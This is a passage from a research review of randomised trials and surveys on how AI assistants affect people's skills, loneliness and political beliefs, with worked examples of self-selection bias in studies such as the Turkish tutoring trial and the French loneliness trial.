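|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced | 53 |
| Colonoscopies analysed | 1,443 | 5,013 | 4,712 |
| When doctors worked without AI | On "off" days, while using AI on others | Before AI and after its removal | In rooms without it, over three years |
| Detection without AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% to 27.2%. Inexperienced: 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change significant after adjustment | Did not decline |

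Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would not explain the Japanese result, since doctors there also worked with AI in some rooms and without it in others. The Norwegian study counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, so it could have missed a fall in detection of the smallest growths. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, so whatever they missed was probably less serious. Both later studies also ran for years, and ordinary practice over that time could have hidden some loss of skill. The Japanese study did not assign patients at random (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026).

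*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. That study justifies a proper trial, but it does not establish that using AI makes doctors worse at finding growths without it.

### The natural experiment nobody has run

None of the studies Fan reviews links, at any meaningful scale, people's use of a general-purpose assistant to how well they later perform without it. She suggests studying rollouts whose timing is unrelated to the users, or encouraging a randomly chosen group to use AI.

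In the most informative version of such a study, a large employer would introduce an assistant office by office, in random order, and test its trainees under supervision and without AI before the first office starts and every few months afterwards. Offices still waiting would show how trainees improve without the assistant, which the Polish study could not show. Usage records would show how much the rollout changed AI use, which Rismanchian and colleagues could not see. Some offices could later lose access for a while, to distinguish a lost skill from a habit that soon returns.

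A rollout with a waiting group would work best where staff cannot use outside chatbots, as on the locked-down computers of a bank or a government department. In a university, most students in the waiting group would use a free chatbot. If 60% of them used one, compared with 80% of students with the official assistant, a true loss of 3 points per user would appear as a difference of only 0.6 points between the groups, and the rollout would be a weak instrument.

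## Skills when access to AI is assigned

In a trial that lasts only an hour or two, researchers can watch both groups work, which keeps the comparison group from using free chatbots, and then test everyone without AI. Several teams have run such trials since 2023, and some found that access to AI lowered scores while others found that it raised them.

Assigning access to an AI assistant at random removes self-selection into access. The groups with and without access would score about the same if nobody had the assistant, so a clear gap between them is an effect of access.

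Random assignment determines who gets access to AI, but not what they ask it for. Suppose that students who ask for answers lose 4 points on a later test and students who ask for explanations gain 3. In a class where 60% ask for answers, access lowers the average score by 1.2 points. In a class where 30% do, access raises it by 0.9 points. Two sound trials of the same assistant could therefore have opposite results.

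### Trials in which scores fell

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. The school assigned students to its ordinary classes at random, and the researchers assigned each class to one of three groups. In each of four 90-minute sessions, students reviewed a topic with their teacher, practised problems, and then took a closed-book exam with very similar problems.

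One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another used a GPT-4 tutor that worked much like ChatGPT. The third used a tutor built on the same model but instructed to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers had also supplied this tutor with correct solutions and lists of common mistakes.

During practice, students without AI earned 28% of the marks. Those with the plain tutor scored 14 percentage points higher, and those with the hint tutor scored 36 points higher. In the exam, students without AI earned 32%. Those who had used the plain tutor scored 5.4 points lower, a difference of about 0.19 standard deviations, which would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 42nd percentile. Those who had used the hint tutor scored 0.4 points lower than students without AI, a difference that chance could easily explain.

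The plain tutor's users most often just asked for the answer, which the tutor got right only 51% of the time. Bastani and colleagues think copying caused the harm, because the tutor's faulty reasoning lowered practice marks but had no detectable effect on the matching exam questions. However, their regression estimates a loss of only 3.5 points on questions the tutor always answered correctly, and the loss was not statistically significant. Wrong answers could therefore account for about a third of the harm, and current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics.

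Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems with or without an assistant that already had the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the others.

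The study's exclusion rules probably inflated this gap. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could solve three problems without knowing any fractions. The rules removed 3% of the AI group and 26% of the control group, so many weak participants remained only in the AI group. If that group contained 44 such extra people, and they solved 20% of the final problems, the rest of the group would have solved about 69%, and the gap would be about 5 percentage points instead of 17.

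Liu and colleagues fixed this in the second experiment by first giving everyone a short test without AI and using the results to decide whom to exclude. The gap was then 6 points (71% against 77%). In the third experiment, which used reading comprehension, people who had used AI solved 76% of the final questions, compared with 89% for those who had not.

People who had used AI also skipped more of the final problems, though the difference was not significant in the second experiment. Nobody lost money by skipping or answering wrongly, so the lower scores may reflect less effort as well as less practice. The test came immediately after the AI was taken away, so it is unclear whether people would still have done worse the next day.

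Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers learning Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each programmer had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks. A randomly chosen half could use a GPT-4o assistant capable of writing all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The sample was small, so this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

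The AI group was not significantly faster. The largest gap in quiz scores was on finding errors in code, which Shen and Tamkin suggest the control group learned by making and fixing errors. The researchers paid everyone a flat fee and asked them to finish as quickly as possible, so people had little reason to study the code the assistant wrote.

### A trial in which scores rose

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 211 Middlebury students to study with or without AI in the spring of 2025. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Both groups could use the web, but only one could use AI, and staff monitored who used it. Everyone then took a test without AI, and another about a week later.

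Access to AI raised scores on the first test by 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations), from an average of 56.3% without AI. A week later, the gain was 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations), from an average of 50.0%, and fell just short of statistical significance at the 5% level (p = 0.068). Students who had used AI in the first session also wrote somewhat better essays without it in the second, but this difference was similarly uncertain.

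About two-thirds of the students with access used the ChatGPT account that the researchers provided. If access affected only the students who used the account, the draw can serve as an instrument for use, which gives an estimated gain for those students of 0.41 standard deviations on the first test.

Some of the gain on the first test may have come from cheating. Students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during that test, by 9.6 percentage points according to their own reports and 5.6 according to the staff. Without the students who admitted breaking the rules, the gain is 0.15 standard deviations, but that comparison is no longer fully random because those students may differ from the rest of their group. The later test is better evidence, since nobody appears to have broken its rules.

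Contractor and Reyes also asked students how much AI had raised, or would have raised, their score on the later test. The measured effect was 3.9 points. Students who had had access to AI estimated 3.0, but those who had not estimated 25.5. In the Turkish trial, users of the plain tutor did not realise that they had learned less, and users of the hint tutor wrongly believed that they had done better in the exam. People's own estimates, like those that Lee and colleagues collected from knowledge workers, are therefore a poor guide to how AI has affected their skills.

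### What could explain the opposite signs

| | People analysed | What they practised | When they took the test | Effect of access (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain tutor | 839 students, including the hint group | Mathematics | Same session | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues, hint tutor | As above | Mathematics | Same session | −0.01 |
| Liu and colleagues, first experiment | 305 adults | Fractions | Immediately | −0.45 |
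| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 585 adults | Fractions | Immediately | −0.20 |
| Liu and colleagues, third experiment | 168 adults | Reading | Immediately | −0.42 |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | A new code library | Immediately | −0.74 |
| Contractor and Reyes | 210 students, then 205 | An unfamiliar topic | Immediately, then a week later | +0.28, then +0.21 |

The most plausible explanation is that the assistant replaced different work in different trials. In the trials where scores fell, people could hand over the kind of work being tested, such as solving fractions. At Middlebury, students could hand over the writing, but the test asked about facts. Students with AI reported spending about 5 percentage points less of their time on writing and 4 points more on reading and searching, which was better preparation for the test. This does not explain why their later essays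 also improved, if they did.

Time and incentives may matter too. Middlebury students earned lottery tickets for correct test answers, which gave them a reason to learn. Those who finished early could not leave straight away, so they gained little by rushing, and both groups used almost all of their 35 minutes. In the Turkish school, practice marks counted towards students' grades, so copying an answer helped them immediately.

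The kind of help also differed between studies. Among the Middlebury students who used ChatGPT, 61% used it only to support their own work, mainly by asking it to explain concepts, and 9% used it only to do the work for them. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61% of people with the assistant mainly asked it for answers. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised empathic communication themselves while AI assessed and guided them. Their skills improved by 0.98 standard deviations, more than in any trial in the table.

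Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so none of the explanations is established. Delayed tests do not always show a gain, either. In a trial of 120 students by Barcaui, which Fan also describes, those who studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later.

### People who asked for explanations

Contractor and Reyes found that students who had used AI to explain things kept their advantage a week later, while students who had used it to write for them lost theirs. This does not show that asking for explanations protects learning, because the students chose how to use AI, and randomly assigning access did not make the two groups alike. The students who asked for explanations should be compared with control students who would have done the same, but nobody knows who those students are. The group that only had AI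 do the work was also small, with about six people.

The second experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how large this kind of self-selection can be.

| | People | Problems solved before the trial | Problems solved after AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly asked for answers | 189 | 76% | 65% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 71% | 76% |
| Had AI but reported not using it | 37 | 78% | 89% |
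| Control group | 277 | 76% | 77% |

People who asked for hints did 11 points better than people who asked for answers. But people who had the assistant and did not use it did 12 points better than the control group, which also worked without AI. Chat records confirm that 31 of these 37 people sent it no messages. The assistant can hardly have taught them fractions, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with. The three easy problems set beforehand barely showed this difference, so they may also have failed to show one between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers. Liu and colleagues accept that these comparisons are not necessarily causal.

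*Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 318 university students learned Python or game theory and then took an exam without AI. Students with access to AI who tried a problem first, checked the AI's answers or corrected its mistakes scored higher than students who copied from it. In both courses, students who already knew more were more likely to use AI in the ways that went with higher scores.

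Yi and colleagues argue that good habits are one reason better-prepared students gain more from AI. But in game theory, adjusting for those habits removed only 14% of the link between university ranking and exam scores, and 19% of the link between prior knowledge and scores. Some of the habits also depend on knowledge, since a student has to understand a problem fairly well to notice when the AI gets it wrong.

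Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers and sorted those with AI into six patterns of use. The 12 people in the three low-scoring patterns averaged about 33% on the quiz, and the 12 in the three high-scoring patterns averaged about 69%, close to the control group's average. Only two people followed the highest-scoring pattern, which was to have the assistant write the code and then ask questions until they understood it. The other 10 in the high-scoring patterns asked for explanations along with the code or asked only about concepts. The programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the difference in scores may arise because better programmers asked better questions.

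To find out whether asking for explanations protects learning, a researcher would have to assign the manner of use at random. It would also help to ask everybody beforehand which kind of help they would choose, and then ignore their answers when drawing lots. An invented example shows what the researcher could learn from the scores on a later test without AI:

| | Assigned answers | Assigned explanations |
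|---|---|---|
| Would have chosen answers | 50 | 55 |
| Would have chosen explanations | 65 | 70 |

If people had chosen their kind of help, those who asked for explanations would have averaged 70 and those who asked for answers 50. Only 5 of those 20 points come from the help itself, and the rest come from differences between the people who chose each kind. People who get help they did not want make it possible to separate the two, as suburban residents who would rather live in the city do in studies of neighborhoods.

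Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly steered learners towards different ways of using the same tool, without first asking their preferences. In four of them, learners steered towards doing more of the thinking did better later, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In a trial by Bassner and colleagues, students learned no more from a tutor designed for teaching than from ChatGPT. In a trial by Franco and colleagues, written guidance led students to paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores.

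These four experiments are much better evidence than comparisons of people who chose for themselves how to use AI. Most of the experiments support the claim that how people use AI affects learning, but the effect may be smaller than those comparisons imply. In one of them, the Turkish trial, students with the hint tutor scored 0.18 standard deviations higher in the exam than students with the plain tutor. Part of that difference may come from the correct solutions that only the hint tutor had.

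### Who takes part, and who stays out

Self-selection can also affect a trial before access to AI is randomly assigned. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI, had this problem when it repeated a study of experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed tasks they planned to do, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. In the original study, in early 2025, AI made tasks take 19% longer. For the new study, which began in August 2025, many programmers did not want to take part if they had to do half of their work without AI. One who did take part said of doing too much work without AI, "my head's going to explode".

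Participants were also selective about their tasks. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Some did not finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of these. METR had also cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

Suppose AI halves the time needed for 40% of a programmer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest, for an average saving of 20%. If the programmer keeps half of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the study, only a quarter of the remaining tasks benefit, and the measured saving is 12.5%. Random assignment still gives a fair comparison for the tasks in the study, but the result understates the saving across all the programmer's tasks.

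METR estimated that AI now cut the time for a task by 18% among programmers from the first study and by 4% among new recruits, but neither result was statistically significant. It thinks the true savings are probably larger, but describes its data as very weak evidence of how much larger. The study measured speed, not skill, but trials of skill face the same difficulty. People who refuse to work without AI may be those who depend on it most. If so, a trial would miss the people whose skills had changed most, which could hide a large loss or a large gain.

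Trials of skill usually set everyone the same task, so people can't hold back particular tasks. Contractor and Reyes also avoided mentioning AI when they recruited students, so neither enthusiasts nor sceptics had a special reason to sign up. Attendance was almost the same in both groups, and 97% of the students returned for the second session. But all the participants attended a selective college where more than 80% of students already used AI, so the trial cannot show how beginners would respond.

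Another problem is that some people in control groups use AI anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were not allowed AI used it, as did 25% in a second pilot with stricter instructions. If a third of the controls use AI and lose as much skill as the group assigned to it, a true loss of 15 points will look like a loss of 10. Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked their online participants not to use outside help. Such help would make the harm look too small if controls used it while practising, but could make it look too large if they used it in the final test.

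### Trials compared with surveys and panels

The 20-point gap in PISA science scores between students who use AI for schoolwork and those who do not is about 0.2 standard deviations, as the scale has a standard deviation of about 100 points. That is almost the same as the loss from the plain tutor in Turkey, but the two results are not directly comparable. The Turkish students took an exam on problems like those they had just practised, while PISA tests what students have learned over years. A small loss on one topic could disappear when the class returns to it, or many small losses could add up.

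Gerlich's correlation of −0.49 between AI use and self-rated critical thinking implies a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations between the half of his sample that used AI more and the half that used it less. That gap is larger than any loss in the trials, which is another reason to suspect that much of it comes from who uses AI and how people rate themselves. In the course on mathematical proof, students who sent more messages to a chatbot scored lower. The direction matches most of the trials, but the trials do not show how much of the difference in the course was caused by the messages.

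The fall in supervised test results among American college students is closer in size to the smaller losses in the trials. Rismanchian and colleagues estimated that the odds of a correct answer were 25% lower, which is equivalent to about 0.16 standard deviations. This is an average over students who used AI and students who did not.

Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other studies that tested people without AI and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). But many researchers have tested assistants designed for teaching, while most students use ordinary chatbots. Fan also cites a review of AI in mathematics education that found signs of substantial publication bias, meaning that studies with favourable results are more likely to be published.

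The largest difference between the Middlebury trial and ordinary study is that the trial fixed study time. A single session without AI raised students' scores by about 1.02 standard deviations, and access to AI added 0.28, so students with access learned about 28% more in the same time. Outside the laboratory, students can use AI to finish sooner. Rismanchian and colleagues estimated that college students' time on word problems fell by 26.9% after ChatGPT's release. If learning were proportional to time, a student who learned 28% more per minute but studied for 26.9% less time would learn about 6% less in total. The two figures come from different subjects and different students, so this calculation only illustrates how AI could increase learning in a trial and still reduce it in a course.

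The trials provide good evidence that people learn less when an assistant gives them the answers to problems they are meant to practise, and weaker evidence that students who study for the same amount of time can learn more with an ordinary chatbot. Neither result shows that ordinary use erodes skills people already have. In most of the trials, people were learning something new. The adults in Liu and colleagues' experiments had presumably learned fractions at school, but a session of about 15 minutes is unlikely to have made them forget. Testing whether years of use erode existing skills would take a much longer trial, and people who already rely on AI may refuse to join it.

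## Wellbeing when conversation with a chatbot is assigned

Lonely people tend to turn to chatbots for company, as Folk and Dunn found in a year-long study, so several teams have run trials in which people are randomly assigned to talk to one. Chatbots reduced loneliness in some trials but increased it or made no difference in others.

### Twenty-eight days of personal conversations

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, describe one of the largest of these trials. Early in 2026 they asked a random half of a sample of French adults to talk to an AI tool about their personal lives at least once a day for 28 days. According to the trial's *Questionnaire*, this half could choose the tool and how long to talk, and anyone new to AI was offered a short video. The other half carried on as usual. Both groups noted each day whether they had talked to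 AI about personal matters, so keeping notes cannot explain a difference between them.

By the end, the people asked to talk to AI were lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with life than the others, and they ate dinner alone more often. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, a Fortune article (Osmonbekov, 2026), puts the number of participants at 12,365 and adds that the AI group spent less time with friends and family. People in that group generally enjoyed the conversations, but they could not judge the effect from how the sessions felt, much like the Turkish students who wrongly believed that the hint tutor had improved their exam results.

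The abstract gives the direction of each effect but not its size, and a trial this large can detect very small effects. Fréget and colleagues expected 8,000 people to finish, and calculated in their analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, that they could then reliably detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. An increase in loneliness of that size would move someone from the middle of the sample to about the 52nd percentile. The harm could therefore be real but too small for most people to notice. It is unlikely to be due to chance, because the researchers chose their outcomes in advance, planned to correct for testing several of them, and found harm in every category.

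The instruction raised social and emotional use of AI "substantially", but the main estimate compares everyone who was asked to talk to a chatbot with everyone who was not, whether or not they followed the instruction. The effect on people whose use changed would be larger than this estimate, as in the example of the university network fault. Any estimate of that effect can only be rough, because participants reported their own days of conversation and the researchers never saw the chats. The researchers expected a fifth of the sample to drop out, but in a pilot with 1,000 people they found no sign that dropout differed between the groups. If the same was true of the main trial, dropout is unlikely to have produced the result.

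The cause of the harm is less clear. Before the trial, Fréget and colleagues suggested that people might dwell on their problems by discussing them every day, or might talk to AI instead of seeing other people. The extra dinners eaten alone fit the second explanation, but people who feel low after dwelling on their problems may also stay at home. A comparison group that wrote about its worries every day without AI would have helped to separate the two explanations. The trial is strong evidence that asking people to have these conversations makes them somewhat lonelier, but weaker evidence that the AI is responsible rather than the daily reflection.

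### Why the gap and the trial can disagree

Fréget and colleagues also planned to compare people who, before the trial began, were using AI for emotional support, company or relationship advice with people who were not. They intended to adjust for age, gender, education, relationship status, household size and how many friends people had at age 15. The number of friends at 15 is a particularly good choice because AI cannot have affected it for almost every adult in the sample.

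Another French survey from January 2026, by the research centre CRÉDOC (2026), found that emotional relationships with AI were linked to loneliness and psychological distress in the raw comparison. Among people under 40, 23% had turned to AI for psychological support, or as a friend or romantic partner.

The gap and the trial's effect are therefore in the same direction. Subtracting the effect from the gap would not separate causation from self-selection, however, because the two describe different people. The gap concerns people who chose to talk to AI, while the trial mostly changed the behaviour of people who had not, since those who already had such conversations every day would continue in either group.

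Suppose that a fifth of adults choose to talk to AI about personal matters, and that they were 0.4 standard deviations lonelier than everyone else before they started. Talking to AI reduces their loneliness by 0.1, but it would raise other people's by 0.1. If everybody follows the instructions, a researcher would find:

| Comparison | Difference in loneliness (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Survey: people who chose AI against everyone else | +0.30 |
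| Trial: people asked to talk to AI against people who carry on as usual | +0.08 |
| Effect on people who chose AI | −0.10 |

The survey and the trial both suggest harm, although AI has helped everyone who chose to use it. To measure its effect on these people, researchers have to persuade some of them to stop using it.

### Asking ChatGPT users to stop

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 Americans, all of whom used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device.

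During the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more among people who stopped for the full period (95% confidence interval about 0.01 to 0.19). They also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Two weeks after the trial, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the control group.

Few participants had been using ChatGPT for company. About 84% used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that, without AI, they had asked relatives, friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked it. An assistant could therefore increase loneliness by removing small reasons to talk to people, even if nobody uses it as a friend. But about 42% of participants described little or no change in their social lives.

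In the control group, 74% of people completed the trial's final survey, compared with 86% of the group that could earn $80 for two weeks without AI. The controls could earn only $5.71, for one day without it. If the missing controls had become less lonely, the trial would overstate the benefit of stopping. But dropout could explain the whole effect only if the roughly 37 extra people missing from the control group had improved by about 0.74 standard deviations more than the rest, which is unlikely. It could more easily explain part of the effect.

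People also knew whether they had given up AI, and some may have expected to feel less lonely. But expectation alone would probably have improved their answers about mood and general wellbeing too, and neither improved significantly. The lasting difference in loneliness is harder to explain, because usage records shared by some participants showed no significant difference in ChatGPT use after the trial. Either the habit of seeing people continued, or people's expectations still influenced their answers.

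This estimate comes close to the effect on the exposed, but it leaves out the most committed users because Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. METR's study of programmers had the same problem, since it missed those who refused to work without AI. Zhao and colleagues' result makes the invented case above, where AI helps everyone who chose it, less likely for ordinary ChatGPT users. It is weak evidence about people who choose a chatbot for company, and a fifth of the participants had never used AI socially.

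Mood and general wellbeing did not change in the trial, so it also gives no support to the idea that AI use caused the higher rate of depressive symptoms that Perlis and colleagues found among daily users. Zhao and colleagues note that Kirk and colleagues (2025) and Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) also found little change in psychological wellbeing over similar periods.

### Assigned topics and chosen minutes

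People can still choose how much to use AI when a researcher controls everything else. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in which people had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They assigned each participant to one of nine combinations of format (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) and topic (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They analysed data from 981 people.

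The assigned condition had no significant effect on loneliness, but people who chose to spend longer with the chatbot had worse outcomes regardless of condition. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, so this association depends heavily on a minority who chose to use the chatbot much more.

Within this sample, the assigned topics and voices made no clear difference, while people who chose to talk for longer tended to be lonelier. Self-selection would produce this pattern, since lonely people may talk for longer. The pattern does not prove self-selection, because the researchers did not assign how long people talked. Longer use could still be harmful even if topic and voice make no difference. Every group used ChatGPT, so the comparison would not reveal an effect that made everyone lonelier, or less lonely, by the same amount.

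The trial in which people stopped using AI is a partial test of whether minutes of use cause loneliness. If they did, the heaviest users should have gained most by stopping. Zhao and colleagues did not find this, although people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did gain more. Their estimate for daily minutes is imprecise, however, and does not rule out a moderate effect.

In the March 2025 version of their paper, Fang and colleagues adjusted for the time people chose to spend and reported some differences between the conditions. As in the earlier example of shyness and loneliness, such an adjustment can create a difference where none exists. If only lonely people talk for long by text, but a pleasant voice makes everybody talk for long, the voice will appear to reduce loneliness among those who talked for long, even though it only changed who did so.

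Dropout and exclusions probably also introduced self-selection into the trial. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which analyses other data from the same trial, reports that 2,539 people enrolled. The researchers lost or excluded 1,558 of them, including 644 who missed too many daily tasks and 101 who used the chatbot too little.

Among people who stayed in the study, 31.6% of those assigned personal topics had said at the start that they would choose AI to discuss personal issues, compared with 20.2% of those assigned non-personal topics. With about 330 people in each topic condition, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. People who did not want to discuss their lives with a chatbot probably dropped out when assigned to do so, which makes the comparison between conditions less reliable than random assignment would suggest.

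### Trials in which a chatbot helped

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026, first a 2024 working paper), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues tested companion apps, which play the part of a friend or partner. People's loneliness fell about as much after using one as after talking to another person, and more than after watching YouTube. It also fell after app sessions spread over a week.

The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial there that reached a different result. For two weeks, each of 296 first-semester students was assigned one daily task, either texting another new student, talking to a chatbot that acted as a supportive friend, or writing a single sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

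| | Comparison | Length | When researchers measured loneliness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Talking to a person, watching YouTube and other activities | Single sessions, and a week | Soon after use | Lower after using a companion |
| UBC | Texting a student, or keeping a journal | Two weeks | Before and after the two weeks | Lower only after texting a student |
| Fréget and colleagues | Carrying on as usual | 28 days | At the end, about the previous two weeks | Higher after talking to AI |
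| Zhao and colleagues | One day without AI | Two weeks | Repeatedly, and two weeks later | Lower after stopping AI |
| Fang and colleagues | Other ways of talking to ChatGPT | 28 days | Over the four weeks | No significant difference between conditions |

The timing of the measurements could explain much of the conflict. Suppose a woman's loneliness is usually 50 on a scale of 100, and a chat lowers it by 5 points for an hour. After a month of chatting instead of phoning friends, her usual level has risen to 53. A researcher would conclude that the chatbot helps if she were asked just after a chat, when her score is 48, but that it harms if she were asked the next morning, when it is 53. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* reports that the students in Canada got some relief in the moment from the chatbot, but that it did not build up over the two weeks.

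The human alternative also differed between the studies. Talking briefly to a stranger online doesn't lead to further contact, so a chatbot can match it. The Canadian students met their partners in person at the start, according to Metko's account of the study in the newsletter BrainPost, and might meet them again on campus. That is a much stronger alternative, which explains why a person did better than the chatbot in one study but not the other.

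It does not explain why the chatbot did no better than a journal. But with about 100 students in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of at least roughly 0.4 standard deviations, or somewhat less after adjusting for earlier loneliness. It could easily have missed an effect the size of the one Zhao and colleagues found, in either direction.

The choice of product probably matters less than the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues suggest. In those experiments, an ordinary assistant reduced loneliness only slightly and a companion chatbot reduced it more, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. This difference could help explain the harm in France, where people could use any AI tool. But the Canadian chatbot, Sam, did not reduce loneliness either, even though it was designed to be an ideal supportive friend.

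Who took part may matter more. In the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, lonelier people gained more from the companions. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness* describes a trial of 120 severely lonely students, randomly assigned either to follow a detailed plan for talking to Replika or to a control group. Someone who rarely sees anybody gives up little by talking to a chatbot, while someone with friends nearby may give up time with them. The French researchers sampled adults in general, so their average could hide a real benefit for very lonely people.

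The activity given to the comparison group matters too. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), one group used Replika for 21 days while the other played word games on a similar website with similar rewards. Both groups therefore had something new to do every day, unlike the French control group.

### People who got the partner they did not want

In two experiments on emotional support, Shi and colleagues had people recall an emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with a human stranger or an AI. The researchers then ignored the choice and randomly assigned each person to talk with one or the other for five minutes. This is the ideal design described in the earlier example of students assigned answers or explanations. The AI was GPT-4o in the first experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the second.

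The results for 944 people show how satisfied each group was, compared with people who chose a human and got one:

| | Talked to a human | Talked to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a human (328 people) | 0 | +0.52 |
| Chose AI (616 people) | +0.08 | +1.30 |

If everyone had talked to the partner they chose, those who talked to AI would have been 1.30 points more satisfied than those who talked to a human. Talking to AI instead of a human raised satisfaction by 1.22 points among people who chose AI and by 0.52 among people who chose a human, an average of about 0.98. When both groups talked to a human, people who chose AI were only 0.08 points more satisfied, so very little of the 1.30 would exist anyway. Self-selection matters here mainly because people who choose AI respond to it more strongly, as Chatman suspected of people who choose to live near stations. AI produced significantly more experienced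 empathy and enjoyment than a human only among people who had chosen it.

Shi and colleagues had a language model rate how empathetic the AI's replies were, and the ratings did not differ between people who had wanted an AI and people who had not. Participants' expectations evidently changed how they experienced similar replies.

However, these are ratings of a five-minute conversation, and people in the French trial enjoyed their conversations while becoming lonelier. Random assignment to the five-minute conversations was also imperfect. People who waited more than three minutes for a human partner got an AI partner instead, and more conversations were lost in the human group. Including everyone who had a conversation did not substantially change the results.

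These trials therefore mostly show how talking to a chatbot affects people like their participants. In the French trial, those were mainly adults who would not otherwise have discussed their lives with an AI every day. If the pattern in satisfaction also held for loneliness, people who chose to talk to AI would do better than the trial suggests. But they might do worse, since people who enjoy the conversations more may have more of them and see friends less. None of these trials asked people who had chosen a chatbot for company to give it up, so its effect on them remains unknown.

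Choices also change with experience. After the five-minute conversations, 70.1% of people who had talked to AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The effect appeared whichever partner they had first wanted.

In the four-week trial with OpenAI, the share who would discuss personal issues with AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among people assigned personal topics, and hardly changed among those assigned non-personal ones. The share who would choose a human for such conversations fell from 82.6% to 72.3% in the personal group. These figures are stated preferences, not records of whom people turned to, and the groups already differed at the start. Still, the results suggest that some people prefer AI because they have used it.

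## Beliefs: surveys of chatbot users and persuasion experiments

In the experiments on emotional support, people chose only between a human and an AI. Someone who asks a chatbot about vaccines or an election also chooses which assistant to ask, what to ask about and how to word the question, and their existing views influence all three choices. A person who already doubts vaccines is more likely to raise the subject and to ask about side effects rather than lives saved. If a survey finds more doubt among chatbot users, their doubts may have existed before they asked the chatbot and led them to ask.

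The answers also depend on who is asking. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026) describes an audit by a Princeton University research centre of 160 American ChatGPT users in the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections. Each user's account sent ChatGPT the same questions four times, twice with its memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the slant of every answer without being told which setting had produced it. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The analysis is preliminary and did not measure whether the answers affected users, but it suggests that a Democrat and a Republican who type identical questions get slightly different answers because of views they already hold.

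People probably also avoid assistants they think lean against them. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment that warned some people about political bias in AI, in some cases with facts about OpenAI's founder chosen to suit the person's party. These warnings made the chatbot less persuasive. An assistant may therefore persuade its own users more than it would persuade other people.

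Most people rarely raise politics with chatbots. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when about 0.51% of American conversations with its assistant, Claude, were about elections or voting. People who do raise politics mostly want information. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classified 248,935 political messages from users and found that 64.7% were requests for information or an explanation.

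### Surveys of views and knowledge

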